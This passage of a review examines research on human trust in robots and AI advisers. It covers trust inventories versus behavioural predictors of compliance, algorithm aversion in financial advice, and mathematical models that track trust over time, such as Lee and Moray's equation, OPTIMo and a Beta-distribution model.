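Designers can change a machine's appearance without changing what it can do, so appearance is a good test of whether trust follows ability. Researchers measure perceived human-likeness with rating scales, such as one from "machinelike" to "humanlike". Kaplan and colleagues found that *anthropomorphism*, the attribution of human qualities to a machine, was one of the factors that predicted trust in AI.

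Much of the evidence concerns wording and presentation rather than a robot's body. According to PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted*, simple human-like cues can make an AI financial adviser as trusted as a romantic partner. But in the same series of experiments, when 376 people chose between a US bond fund and a riskier emerging-markets fund, they were more likely to listen to a partner, with or without AI assistance, than to an AI system alone.

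The cadets who searched simulated buildings worked with robots that looked like either a robot or a dog. Gurney and colleagues included the first robot's type in their analysis, meaning its appearance, whether it admitted mistakes and whether it stated its confidence. Together these features accounted for less than 5% of the variation in later compliance, no more than chance could explain. But this is weak evidence about appearance, because each cadet went on to work with seven other robots, and the analysis could detect an effect of the first robot's appearance only if that effect lasted.

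### An inventory against a single choice

If disposition to trust affects compliance, people who score high on the inventory should follow a robot's advice more often. Gurney and colleagues checked this in the three building-search experiments, whose participants completed the 12-item inventory before they started. They compared inventory scores with a much simpler predictor, whether the person followed the robot's first recommendation.

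They used linear regression to estimate how later compliance changes with each predictor. They first predicted compliance from the experimental conditions alone, such as the type of explanation the robot gave. Then they added the inventory score, the first choice, or both, and used an *F-test* to check whether the addition reduced the unexplained variation by more than chance would. They measured later compliance as the share of all remaining recommendations that the person followed.

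| | 24-building search | Cadets' search | 45-building search |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 198 | 49 | 148 |
| Variation explained by conditions alone | 42.0% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| With the inventory added | 42.2% | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| With the first choice added | 45.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| With both added | 45.3% | 16.5% | 17.7% |
| Change in later compliance per inventory point | +0.7 points | +0.4 points | −5.2 points |
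| Change in later compliance if the person complied first | +8.6 points | +4.3 points | +11.5 points |

(The last two rows are in percentage points and come from the analyses with one of the two measures added.)

In the 24-building search, the disposition inventory did not significantly improve the prediction of compliance (F = 0.832, p = 0.363). The first choice did (F = 11.032, p = 0.001). People who followed the first recommendation followed about two more of the remaining 23 than people who did not. Compliance over the first set of eight buildings was a better predictor still, raising the explained variation in compliance in the other two sets from 45% to 51%.

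But neither measure accounted for nearly as much of the variation as the experimental conditions, which included the robot's reliability and how it explained its recommendations. Those conditions alone accounted for 42%. The robot's characteristics mattered much more than anything measured about the person, as the meta-analyses would suggest.

The cadets' results are weak. The inventory again added nothing to the prediction (F = 0.112, p = 0.739). The first choice improved it (F = 6.071, p = 0.017), but the full set of predictors still explained only about 9% of the variation, after a correction for the number of predictors, and was not statistically significant. Compliance across the cadets' whole first mission of 15 buildings did not predict compliance in the remaining 105, which is odd because an average of 15 choices should be a steadier measure than one choice. The change of robot after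 each mission may explain this, if the first choice mainly predicted what the cadets did in the rest of the first mission. With only 49 people, the first-choice result may also be due to chance.

In the 45-building search, higher inventory scores predicted less compliance, the opposite of what was expected (F = 8.885, p = 0.003). Each extra point on the scale was associated with about 5 percentage points less compliance, or roughly two more recommendations ignored. People who complied with the first recommendation complied nearly 12 percentage points more often afterwards than those who did not, a difference of about five of the remaining 44 buildings.

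In that experiment, the robot made its first mistake at the sixth building for every participant, so Gurney and colleagues could also look at what people did next. Those who followed its recommendation for the seventh building had a compliance rate almost 19 percentage points higher over the remaining 38 buildings. Average compliance over the first seven buildings predicted later compliance about as well. Either measure raised the share of variation explained from under 4% to about 22%.

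The inventory therefore failed differently in the 45-building search than in the other two. It accounted for 5.6% of the variation there, compared with 8.5% for the first choice, and it still added to the prediction when the first choice was included. However, people with higher trust scores tended to comply less. The inventory could have helped forecast compliance in that search, but the result is hard to reconcile with the belief that a trusting disposition leads to compliance.

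Gurney and colleagues also found that inventory scores did not predict the first choice, or the first five choices, in any of the three experiments, although the inventory's creators expected it to predict early behaviour, before people have had much experience. They call this strong evidence that disposition is unrelated to early compliance. That is too confident for the cadets, since one scale point could plausibly have raised or lowered their chance of complying on the first choice by 18 percentage points. The 24-building search is more informative, because its results make an increase of more than about 6 or 7 percentage points per scale point unlikely.

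The three datasets are also less independent than they look, because they all came from the same research programme and the same kind of simulated search. Gurney and colleagues cite the original report of the 24-building experiment as an example of the inventory failing to predict. They had already used the 45-building data in *Measuring and Predicting Human Trust in Recommendations from an AI Teammate* (2022), where they also concluded that a behavioural measure did better than a trust inventory. Other researchers have had mixed results, and the 2023 paper cites two studies in which the inventory had some predictive value with robots.

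It is not surprising that a person's first choice predicts their later ones, because they are the same kind of act in the same task and, in two of the experiments, involve the same type of robot. Gurney and colleagues acknowledge that past behaviour predicts later behaviour only over short periods, in similar decisions and for people whose habits are stable. The first choice also doesn't explain why people complied. If the robot's first recommendation is to wear gear, a searcher who trusts it and a searcher who always wears gear will make the same choice. The finding is still useful because it shows that people differ consistently in how they respond to a robot, and that a questionnaire about human nature misses most of the difference.

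### Preferring a human and following the machine

A preference for human advice seems more closely related to the decision to follow advice than a general view of humanity is. Kappes and colleagues at City St George's, University of London, tested whether this preference affects how much people learn from AI, in experiments published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* in 2026. According to *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*, a Ukrainian news report by Ракурс, more than 1,250 people first said whether they would rather have advice from a person or from AI. They then made investment decisions, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned adviser, and could change their decisions. Real winnings depended on the result. Most preferred human advisers, but AI advice influenced them just as much as human advice did.

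Musso and Kappes (2023), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, describe two experiments of the same design, with 138 and 578 participants, which were probably an earlier stage of this work. They measured influence by the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final investment − initial investment) / (advice − initial investment)

Someone who plans to invest £100, hears a recommendation of £200 and settles on £143 has given the advice a weight of 0.43, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely. The average weight in the first experiment was also 0.43, and it did not differ between AI and human advisers. The second experiment replicated this.

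Stated preferences were milder than the phrase "algorithm aversion" suggests. In the first experiment, the average was 56.78 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), only slightly above indifference. People who strongly preferred one kind of adviser did give more weight to advice from that kind. Musso and Kappes conclude that preferences "barely matter", which is fair for the average participant but not for people with strong views.

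The reported explanation for the results of the 2026 experiments is that people's attitudes to AI and how much they learn from it have different causes. Similarly, someone may prefer videos but learn more from text. The researchers see the same difference between attitudes and behaviour outside the laboratory, where young people dislike AI more than older people do but also use it more.

Part of the gap has a simpler explanation. Participants compared the two advisers when they stated a preference, but in the investment task they received advice from only one, which the experimenters assigned at random. Someone who preferred the human but was assigned the AI system had only its recommendation to go on, and that recommendation might still be useful. Outside the experiment, the same person might never ask the AI system at all. The experiments therefore show that disliking AI gives people little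 protection from its influence once they have read its advice, but they leave open whether dislike affects people's decision to seek that advice.

Other research has found that people are generally less likely to follow financial advice if they know AI was involved. In the study, described in The Conversation's *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?*, 3,600 people in the United States imagined receiving stock market advice from human experts, AI, or both together. Women, people who knew more about AI, and supporters of the Democratic Party were 7% to 10% more open to advice involving AI. People also trusted a system more if the researchers said it used "ordinary least squares", a simple way of fitting a straight line to data, than if they said it used "deep learning".

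The two sets of results are hard to reconcile from the study designs alone. Musso and Kappes's participants made 26 or 32 decisions and could see each recommendation next to their own first answer, which may have drawn their attention to the recommendation itself and away from its source. Participants in the American study had to imagine the situation, and the label may have been its most vivid detail. To test these explanations, an experiment would have to vary both the label and the number of decisions in the same task.

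### Trusting AI because one distrusts people

The backwards result in the 45-building search suggests another possibility, because the inventory asks about trust in people. Someone who thinks most people are dishonest or incompetent might find a machine more attractive for that reason.

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas propose a mechanism they call *deferred trust*, in which someone who distrusts other people relies instead on an AI system that seems more neutral or competent. They gave 55 psychology and nursing students at a Colombian university 30 scenarios, ranging from finding out when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge on someone. For each scenario, the students chose an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest as their guide. Overall, they chose adults most often (35%), followed by AI (28%). In a group of nine largely factual scenarios, AI received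 74% of the choices.

The researchers then trained a machine-learning model to predict who would choose AI in three scenarios where it was popular. In all three, the model predicted that students who reported less trust in priests, peers and adults would be more likely to choose AI.

However, the model did not predict students' choices very well. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas emphasise its average precision of 0.86 to 0.88, but this score is automatically high when most people make the choice being predicted. Their other figures imply that about 80% of students chose AI in each of these scenarios. Always guessing "AI" would therefore have been right about 80% of the time, whereas the model was right between 61% and 71% of the time. The area under the ROC curve, which allows for how common each choice is, was between 0.54 and 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Trust in people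 may be related to choosing AI, but the relationship was barely detectable with 55 students.

Part of the relationship also comes from the study's design. The students had to pick one guide, so choosing AI meant not choosing an adult. Students with little trust in priests will pick a priest less often, so they must pick other guides, possibly AI, more often, even if they think no more highly of AI than anyone else does. People who trust their friends completely might still sensibly use a chatbot to look up a date, so choosing AI need not indicate distrust.

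The same explanation does not directly apply to the building search, because nobody there had to choose between the robot and a human scout. If distrust of people generally made machines more appealing, the inventory should also have had a negative relationship with compliance in the other two searches, but the relationship was close to zero in both. For now, deferred trust is at best a possible reason for one unexpected result. It is worth testing on a larger sample, with an experiment that makes people distrust a human adviser and then measures how much they rely on an AI system.

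### Why general trust predicts so little

Gurney and colleagues list the assumptions that must hold for the inventory to predict compliance. Trust must be a lasting trait, and the inventory must measure it accurately. The trait must apply to every kind of thing a person might trust, including machines, and more trust must lead to more compliance. If any of these assumptions were false, the inventory would predict compliance poorly, and they cannot tell from their data which one failed.

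The inventory's origin in online shopping does little to explain why it fails with robots. McKnight and colleagues built it for shoppers and checked it against what people said they would do. This is a weakness, and researchers may have borrowed the wrong instrument. But shoppers and searchers both have to decide whether to depend on a stranger, so an inventory that measured a general readiness to do so should have worked in both settings.

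A better explanation is that the questions are too general. Lee and See had already observed that there seemed to be no reliable relationship between global and specific trust. The same problem occurs outside research on machines. Davidson and Jaccard (1979) asked women about their attitudes to birth control and recorded two years later whether they had used the pill. Use had a correlation of 0.08 with attitudes to birth control in general, 0.32 with attitudes to the pill, and 0.57 with attitudes to using the pill during the next two years. The women's general attitudes were real, but they were not attitudes to using the pill. Believing that most professionals are competent is at least as far removed from deciding whether to put on a gas mask as general attitudes to birth control are from using the pill.

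Researchers who defend trust as a predictor can therefore reply that Gurney and colleagues tested the wrong kind of trust. *Explicating the trust process* predicts that general beliefs will matter less once people have seen the machine work. A fairer test would measure how much people trust this robot to detect chemical threats, shortly before they decide whether to enter the next building. Two studies give this reply some support. Lee and Moray's operators rated their trust in the automation they were using, and those ratings, compared with their self-confidence, helped explain what they did. Musso and Kappes found that people's intention to take advice from a given source was a better predictor of how much advice they took than their preference between sources.

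The remaining explanation is that even trust in a specific machine does not drive compliance. Gurney and colleagues mention studies of the COVID-19 pandemic in which trust was associated with compliance in Europe, but compliance in Singapore was poor despite general trust in the government. In the building search, the cost of gear and the fear of a virtual death could have led people to comply or refuse regardless of what they thought of the robot. Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment is stronger evidence for this explanation because it asked about trust in the specific alarm, and people's estimates of how often the alarm was right still predicted their responses better than trust did.

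The defenders are probably right that specific questions predict behaviour better, but this doesn't show that trust is the reason. The closer a question is to "will you follow the next recommendation?", the better the answer will predict behaviour, whatever the person's reasons. A searcher who intends to wear gear because it takes only ten seconds to put on will say yes, and so will one who thinks the robot is excellent. An experimenter could tell them apart by making the gear slower to put on without changing the robot. The first searcher should then start ignoring warnings long before the second does.

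## Models that track a person's trust over time

To track a person's trust over time, researchers represent it as a number and write a formula that changes the number after each event. The number is a *latent variable*, which means that researchers infer it from what people report or do. Single measurements, which Guo and Yang (2020) call "snapshots" in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, do not show how trust changes between them. A questionnaire given before a search cannot record what happens to a searcher's trust when the robot makes its first mistake, and two people may give the same rating at the end although one has been losing trust for an hour and the other gaining it.

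Machines can use the same formulas to choose their actions. The table-clearing robot in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), for example, moves the plastic bottles first and leaves the wine glass until it estimates that the person trusts it enough.

### Turning constructs into variables

Most models give the psychological constructs roughly these roles:

| Construct | Role in the model | In the building search |
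|---|---|---|
| Disposition to trust | Starting value | Trust before the first door |
| Experience | Change after each result | A rise after good advice, a fall after bad |
| Inertia or forgetting | Weight on the past | How much a mistake at the second building still matters at the tenth |
| Self-confidence | A rival that trust must exceed | Whether she prefers the robot's reading to her own |
| Perceived risk | Threshold for acting | How much trust she needs before going in without gear |

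Psychological theory doesn't establish how a model should combine the components of trust. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) describes an early proposal by Bonnie Muir, who treated trust as the sum of three expectations: that the world will go on working as it does, that the partner is competent, and that it will meet its responsibilities. Adding them lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. On a scale from 0 to 1, a highly competent saboteur who scores 1 on the first two expectations and 0 on the third gets two-thirds of the maximum by addition but zero by multiplication. Muir also wrote a longer equation that contained both sums and products, each with its own weight, so that researchers could use data to choose between them. But estimating the weights would require measuring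 each expectation separately, which is difficult.

Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026), in *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, reviewed 101 papers from 2013 to 2023, selected from 1,916 search results. Each paper proposed a mathematical model of trust and tested it in an experiment. Some of the models represent a person's trust in a robot, and others represent the robot's trust in someone else. The review describes two main approaches to modelling people's trust in robots. A deterministic model calculates a single level of trust from what has happened, while a probabilistic model assigns a probability to each possible level. The review excluded models that researchers had only fitted to trust ratings from an earlier study, because those models did not exist before the interaction and so had not helped a robot make better-informed decisions.

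### Trust as a time series

Lee and Moray built the first widely used model of this kind in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems* (1992). Their participants ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust in it from 1 to 10 after every trial. Lee and Moray then looked for the equation that best predicted each rating from the previous one and from what had happened in the plant. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give the fitted values, which multiply out to:

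T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1)

*T* is trust, *t* is the current trial and *t−1* the one before. *P* is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. *F* is the size of a fault, coded from 1 (a control was 15% off the operator's setting) to 4 (35% off).

Suppose performance stays at 80 and there have been no faults for some time, so *F* is 0. Trust settles at 9.1. A fault of size 4 on a single trial then lowers it to 6.2. Trust recovers most of the loss on the next trial, when the fault is gone, rising to 8.6. The rest of the loss lingers, with trust at 8.8 and then 8.9 on the following trials, because each rating carries over 57% of the one before. A real fault would probably reduce the plant's output too. If performance also fell to 60 on the trial with the fault, trust would drop to 4.9.

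The equation includes nothing earlier than the previous trial, *t−1*. Lee and Moray's software added older trials one at a time, and the effects of any before *t−1* were indistinguishable from noise. Those trials still influenced people's trust indirectly, since the previous rating already reflects them.

The equation can predict trust values outside the scale. With perfect performance and no faults, predicted trust settles at 11.4 out of 10, so anyone using the equation has to cap its predictions at 10. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues add that Lee and Moray did not explain why these quantities should combine linearly, and that performance and faults have to be redefined for each new task.

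Raeth and Reising faced this second problem when they adapted the equation for fighter pilots. They added danger as a factor, extended the fault scale to cover a total breakdown, and replaced the previous trial with a weighted average of many earlier moments. The weights declined gradually for experienced pilots and sharply for inexperienced ones. In a simulated mission with two equipment failures, trust fell to 46% and then 45% of its maximum for the experienced pilot, and to 45% and then 42% for the inexperienced one. No pilots took part, so the results show only what the assumptions imply. Raeth and Reising concede that experimental data did not support their new fault scale.

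The time series model better explained operators' behaviour in the plant where it was developed. Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which shares its title with the later article, used a similar equation to predict how much operators used three automatic controllers. Trust, self-confidence and a personal bias for each operator accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation. The model also described operators' behaviour in a further experiment with different faults. The biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes to automation, which is stronger evidence that disposition matters than the trust inventory provided in the building searches. However, Lee estimated the biases from operators' use of the controllers, whereas the inventory was used to predict behaviour in advance.

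### A preference that builds up until it tips

Lee and Moray's equation produces a trust rating but does not convert it into a decision. For that step, Gao and Lee (2006) used *decision field theory*, a psychological theory in which a person's preference between two options builds up over time as their attention moves between possible outcomes.

An operator choosing between automatic and manual control may be thinking about two possible faults, one in the automation and one that would spoil manual control. Suppose, for illustration, that she gains 5 points if her choice avoids the fault and loses 10 if it doesn't. If 30% of her attention is on the automation fault and the rest is on the manual one, automatic control feels worth 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 5 = 0.5 points and manual control feels worth −5.5. If an alarming reading then raises the automation fault's share of her attention to 60%, automatic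 control feels worth −4 and manual control −1. Automation has gone from 6 points ahead to 3 points behind, even though the plant may not have changed.

She does not change her mind immediately, though. As Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues set out the model, Gao and Lee calculate her preference for automation *P* at each step *n* as:

P(n) = (1 − s) P(n−1) + s·d + ε(n)

Here *d* is automation's average lead, *ε* is random variation as her attention wanders, and *s* is the speed of change, between 0 and 1. The original theory added the full lead at each step, so a constant lead of 6 with *s* = 0.2 would eventually produce a preference of 30. Gao and Lee multiplied the lead by *s*, so preference settles at 6, the same as the lead.

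Her preference starts at 6, and the lead drops to −3. With *s* = 0.2 and the random part ignored, her preference over the next five steps is 4.2, 2.8, 1.6, 0.7 and −0.1. If she switches to manual control as soon as her preference falls below zero, she switches at the fifth step. If switching takes some effort and she waits until her preference falls below −1, she switches at the seventh.

Gao and Lee used the same kind of equation for trust and self-confidence, so both move gradually towards the latest evidence. A fault reduces trust, a clumsy manual adjustment reduces self-confidence, and the operator's preference between automatic and manual control switches when one has outweighed the other for long enough. This fits Lee and Moray's finding that people use automation when they trust it more than themselves, but adds a delay before they switch. It also explains how an operator could give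 the same trust and self-confidence ratings on two occasions but use automatic control on one and manual on the other, because her preference depends on where it started as well as on the current evidence.

### Inferring trust from interventions

A robot working with someone can't ask them to rate their trust every few seconds, but it can observe when they take over control. Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek's Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo, 2015) uses these takeovers to help estimate the person's trust. It is a *dynamic Bayesian network*, a set of variables linked by probabilities in which the state at one moment affects the state at the next.

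*Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) reports a test of a trust-tracking model with 21 people who supervised a simulated drone as it followed boundaries such as a highway or a coastline. They could steer by pushing a stick on a gamepad, and the drone resumed control when they let go. Every 5 to 10 seconds they were prompted to report by button whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. After each of ten short sessions they rated their trust on a scale from 0 to 1.

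The model divides the session into windows of, say, three seconds and goes through two steps in each. It first predicts how the drone's performance will have changed the person's trust:

expected trust now = previous trust + a + b × performance + c × (change in performance)

Performance runs from 0 to 1. *a*, *b* and *c* vary by person, and for one participant they were −0.0089, 0.0153 and 0.0029. A window of good performance therefore raised that participant's expected trust by 0.0064. The first window of failure lowered it by 0.0118, and each further one lowered it by 0.0089. A minute without failures would add about 0.13.

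In the second step, the model checks the prediction against what the person did. An intervention is more likely at some levels of trust than at others, so observing one changes how likely each level is. With only three possible levels and invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Trust | Probability before | Chance of intervening | Product | Probability after an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
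| 0.3 | 20% | 80% | 0.16 | 41% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 40% | 0.20 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 10% | 0.03 | 8% |

The last column shows each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.39. The average estimate of trust falls from 0.63 to 0.50. OPTIMo does the same calculation with 300 levels of trust, and also uses button presses and ratings as evidence. It starts by treating every level as equally likely because participants had found it hard to rate a robot they had never used.

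An intervention may have nothing to do with trust. Participants also took over to steer the drone towards a new boundary, and OPTIMo has a separate term for this. If a change of boundary makes an intervention almost certain at every level of trust, the figures in the third column are nearly equal and the probabilities of each trust level barely change.

Xu fitted the model to each person's first five sessions and predicted the other five. With one 150-second window, the typical error in predicting a trust rating was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and with three-second windows it was 0.16. (This is the *root-mean-square error*, which gives large misses extra weight.) A version of Lee and Moray's equation fitted to everyone together had an error of 0.14, but it used information about the drone's accuracy that a robot would not normally have. Versions fitted to each person separately had much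 larger errors, 0.27 and 0.32, perhaps because five ratings are too few to fit a regression.

OPTIMo's predictions had a statistically significant correlation with the trust ratings of 7 of the 21 participants. Each participant had only five test ratings, so only a very strong relationship could reach significance. A simpler measure, a running total of "gained" presses minus "lost" presses, correlated significantly with the ratings of 8 participants. Counting button presses therefore tracked the direction of a person's trust over ten sessions about as well as the full network did. Unlike the running total, OPTIMo can also estimate trust on the rating scale itself and update that estimate when the person presses nothing.

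### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang proposed a simpler probabilistic model that needs only a record of whether the robot succeeded or failed at each task. It represents a person's trust with a *Beta distribution*, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The average of the curve is the predicted trust:

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. These amounts and the starting values of α and β differ from person to person.

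Suppose a searcher starts with α = 5 and β = 2, so her trust is 5/7, or 0.71. For her, a success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 3 to β. The robot's first recommendation is wrong:

| | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 2 | 0.714 |
| After one failure | 5 | 5 | 0.500 |
| After 3 successes | 8 | 5 | 0.615 |
| After 7 successes | 12 | 5 | 0.706 |
| After 8 successes | 13 | 5 | 0.722 |

One failure takes away 0.21, and it takes eight successes in a row to get back above the starting point.

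Her behaviour may recover sooner than her trust. Suppose she treats trust as the probability that the robot's all-clear is right, that gear takes 120 seconds to put on, and that a virtual death carries a 300-second penalty. By the precaution rule, she should wear gear when the risk is above 120/300, or 0.4, which is when her trust is below 0.6. She goes in without gear at first, puts it on after the failure, and leaves it off again after three successes, although she still trusts the robot less than she did at the start. With the original gear, which took 10 seconds, she would need trust of 0.97 to go without. She would wear it throughout, so her behaviour would not show that her trust had changed.

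Later failures lower her trust by less. After 45 successes and 5 failures, α is 50 and β is 17, so her trust is 0.746. Another failure lowers it to 0.714, a drop of 0.03, compared with 0.21 for the first failure. She still needs nine successes to make up for it, because each success now raises her trust by less too.

If the robot's reliability *r* never changes, trust eventually settles at a fixed level:

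long-run trust = *r*·*w*ₛ / (*r*·*w*ₛ + (1 − *r*)·*w*_f)

where *w*ₛ and *w*_f are the amounts added for a success and a failure. With 1 and 3, a robot that is right 90% of the time ends up with trust of 0.75, and one that is right 80% of the time with 0.57. Only someone who gave successes and failures equal weight would end up with trust equal to the robot's reliability. Guo and Yang call people who fit the model "Bayesian rational decision makers", but the name is generous to anyone who counts each failure three times, unless failures really are three times as informative or the person is allowing for what they cost.

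Guo and Yang tested the model on data from an existing experiment in which 39 people steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' pictures for threats. The drones' alerts were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Everyone completed 100 trials and rated their trust after each. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang started from the values that fitted the other 38 people, adjusted them to the person's first ten ratings, and then gave the model one of every ten later ratings.

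| Model | 21 drone supervisors | 39 drone operators |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Moray's type | 0.14 (fitted to everyone), 0.27–0.32 (fitted to individuals) | 0.101 |
| OPTIMo | 0.12 (long windows), 0.16 (short windows) | 0.139 (robot's performance only) |
| Beta model | not tested | **0.072** |

(Typical error in predicting a trust rating between 0 and 1.)

The two columns come from different tasks, so figures can't be compared across them. In the second column, the Beta model was clearly the most accurate, but the data contained no interventions of the kind OPTIMo relies on, so Guo and Yang restricted both older models to the robot's performance history. The result shows that the Beta model makes better use of that history, but not that it would beat OPTIMo on OPTIMo's own task.

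The model was also more accurate when it received new ratings more often, with an error of 0.059 for a rating every two trials and 0.085 for one every 25. Most people's trust changed little after the early trials, so a rule that repeated their last rating might also have done well, but Guo and Yang did not include one in their comparison.

A minority did not fit the pattern. Guo and Yang call some of them oscillators, because their trust kept rising and falling, and others disbelievers, because they hardly trusted the drones at any point. A statistical procedure sorted people into groups partly by how badly the model predicted their trust, so the oscillators may have little in common except a poor fit. They could include both people who reacted sensibly to something the model leaves out and people who answered at random.

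### What the models reproduce and what they miss

Guo and Yang built their model around three earlier findings: a person's current trust depends on their trust a moment before, failures usually change trust more than successes do, and trust stabilizes with experience. The fitted values showed most participants giving failures more weight, which agrees with the second finding. But a failure does not always change trust more in the model. If the searcher's α is 1 and her β is 9, her trust is 0.10. A success would raise it by 0.08, while a failure would lower it by only 0.02, because it is already close to zero.

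The Beta model counts only total successes and failures, so it cannot reproduce any effect of their order. Ten successes followed by two failures leave trust exactly where two failures followed by ten successes would. Lee and Moray's equation would give the recent failures much more weight. Relying on totals also makes the Beta model slow to adjust when a robot changes. Suppose the searcher's robot gets 25 of its first 50 recommendations wrong, which lowers her trust to 0.28, and then receives a new sensor and makes no more errors. She would need 163 correct recommendations to regain her original trust of 0.71. Most people would presumably regain their trust sooner, especially if someone told them about the sensor. Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes the robot's ability is constant.

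The drones in their experiment produced both misses and false alarms, but the Beta model doesn't distinguish between them. A searcher who has seen five false alarms should doubt the robot's warnings, and one who has seen five misses should doubt its all-clears, but the model assigns both searchers the same trust. Weighting the errors differently would let a miss lower trust more than a false alarm, but a single trust value still couldn't be high for warnings and low for all-clears. To represent that, a modeller would need one trust variable for warnings and another for all-clears, and would have to decide how much an error of one kind affects trust in the other kind of message.

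Wiczorek and Manzey's chemical-plant experiment is harder to explain with these models, because participants trusted an alarm that was right 10% of the time more than one that was right half the time. In the Beta model, a more reliable machine always ends up with more trust, and the performance terms in Lee and Moray's equation and OPTIMo also raise trust when the machine performs better. If people's trust ratings partly reflect how predictable a machine is, as Wiczorek and Manzey suggest, the models are tracking the wrong property of the machine.

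The models also assume that people find out promptly whether the robot was right. A searcher who puts on protective gear after a chemical warning and sees no danger may never learn whether there was gas. Her trust might not change, or she might count the episode as a success because she came to no harm, and the models can't predict which.

### Trust, habit or effort

A model's "trust" variable may measure something other than trust. Suppose an operator leaves the automation on out of habit, or because taking over requires a little effort. A model fitted to her button presses will yield a steady value that predicts them well, and a researcher may report that her trust is high. Gao and Lee's threshold may have the same problem. In the example above, the operator who switched two steps late had the same opinion of the automation as the one who switched promptly, and differed only in how much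 effort she was willing to make.

OPTIMo's example participant shows how little the level of trust may contribute. The fitted formula for the probability of an intervention is:

S(131.2 − 157.1 × trust − 9887 × change in trust + 83.8 × outside cause)

where *S* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that large positive numbers become near-certainty. If trust is constant at 0.80, an intervention is 99.6% likely. At 0.87 it is 0.4% likely. That looks like a sharp threshold for trust, but trust is hardly ever constant in this model. When the drone starts to fail, expected trust drops by 0.0118, which adds about 117 to the sum and makes an intervention almost certain at any level of trust. While the drone is doing well, expected trust rises by 0.0064 per window, and an intervention becomes likely only if trust is below about 0.43. Over most of the scale, then, the formula comes close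 to saying that this person takes over when the drone fails. An observer could have predicted that without mentioning trust.

Modellers can reply that they have allowed for other causes. OPTIMo includes a personal tendency to micromanage, a term for outside reasons to intervene and another for accidental button presses, which participants admitted to. Xu tied the hidden variable to people's own trust ratings as well as their behaviour. The ratings seem to carry separate information, because when participants went through each set of scenes a second time, they intervened about as often but their trust ratings differed significantly.

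This reply partly succeeds. If trust ratings can change while interventions stay the same, people are reporting something that a habit of pressing the stick does not explain. But that also makes interventions a poor guide to what people are reporting, and a robot that relies only on interventions will miss the change. The extra terms help less than they seem to, because the micromanaging term is a constant. It can represent someone who always interferes a lot, but not someone who interferes less towards the end of the hour because her thumb is tired. In the model, that decline would look like growing trust. The game's scoring also discouraged people from intervening, since they earned points at a tenth of the usual rate while steering.

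Fitting a model to ratings avoids the problem with button presses but introduces a similar one. Guo and Yang's participants rated their trust 100 times in about an hour. Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams*, warn that people who answer the same questions repeatedly may get tired of them or stick close to their earlier answers. The Beta model captures well how ratings settle over time, but some of that settling could come from participants repeating similar ratings even while their trust was still changing.

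An experimenter could change the effort of intervening without changing the robot, as with the slower gear in the building search. If a stiffer stick makes people intervene less, OPTIMo without ratings will infer that they trust the drone more. If their trust ratings don't change, the model's trust variable partly reflects the stick's stiffness. This hardly matters for a robot that only has to forecast the next intervention, because the forecast can be right even when the inferred trust is wrong. It matters much more to someone deciding how to respond to the forecast. An operator who distrusts the automation might need evidence that it works, while one who finds it tedious to take over needs a stick that is easier to use.

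### Simulated people as test subjects

Running enough people through variations like these is expensive. As an alternative, Nguyen and colleagues explore simulating the human members of a team with large language models, and call the simulations "human digital twins". A researcher can instruct one twin to be trusting and another to be wary, put both through the same series of events, and repeat the exercise with a more competent or more transparent AI teammate. Unlike the models above, this approach has no equation for trust. The language model produces a person's messages, choices and questionnaire answers, and the researcher measures trust from those as they would with a human.

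Nguyen and colleagues analysed messages from an earlier experiment with human teams and an AI adviser to find out what a realistic twin would have to reproduce. They looked for links between how teammates wrote and four ratings, including trust in the AI's recommendations and in its explanations. Some kinds of empathetic message appeared to raise trust, while others, such as those that made suggestions, appeared to lower it. These results are exploratory. The method infers causes from existing data, so it can go wrong if something unmeasured, such as a team already being in difficulty, affects both the messages and the ratings.

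Trust is also hard to measure in simulated people, or twins. Nguyen and colleagues note that real people may accept more suggestions when they are busy without trusting the machine more, so a twin that complies more often does not necessarily trust more. Language models may also handle rating scales poorly, and many twins register only the order of events, not the time between them, so they would have trouble representing someone who calms down over a weekend.

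Testing these twins may also be circular, because the language models behind them probably learned from decades of writing on trust in automation. A twin that loses trust sharply after a failure and regains it slowly may be reproducing the textbook account rather than predicting how a person would react to this particular robot. A better test would use a result that surprised researchers, such as the higher trust in the alarm that was nearly always wrong, and change the details enough that the twin could not simply reproduce the original experiment. Twins that passed could help researchers choose which experiments to run. Those experiments would still need human participants, because simulating a person with a language model cannot show whether a stiffer stick changes someone's trust or only their willingness to use their thumb.

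## Machines that plan around their partner's trust

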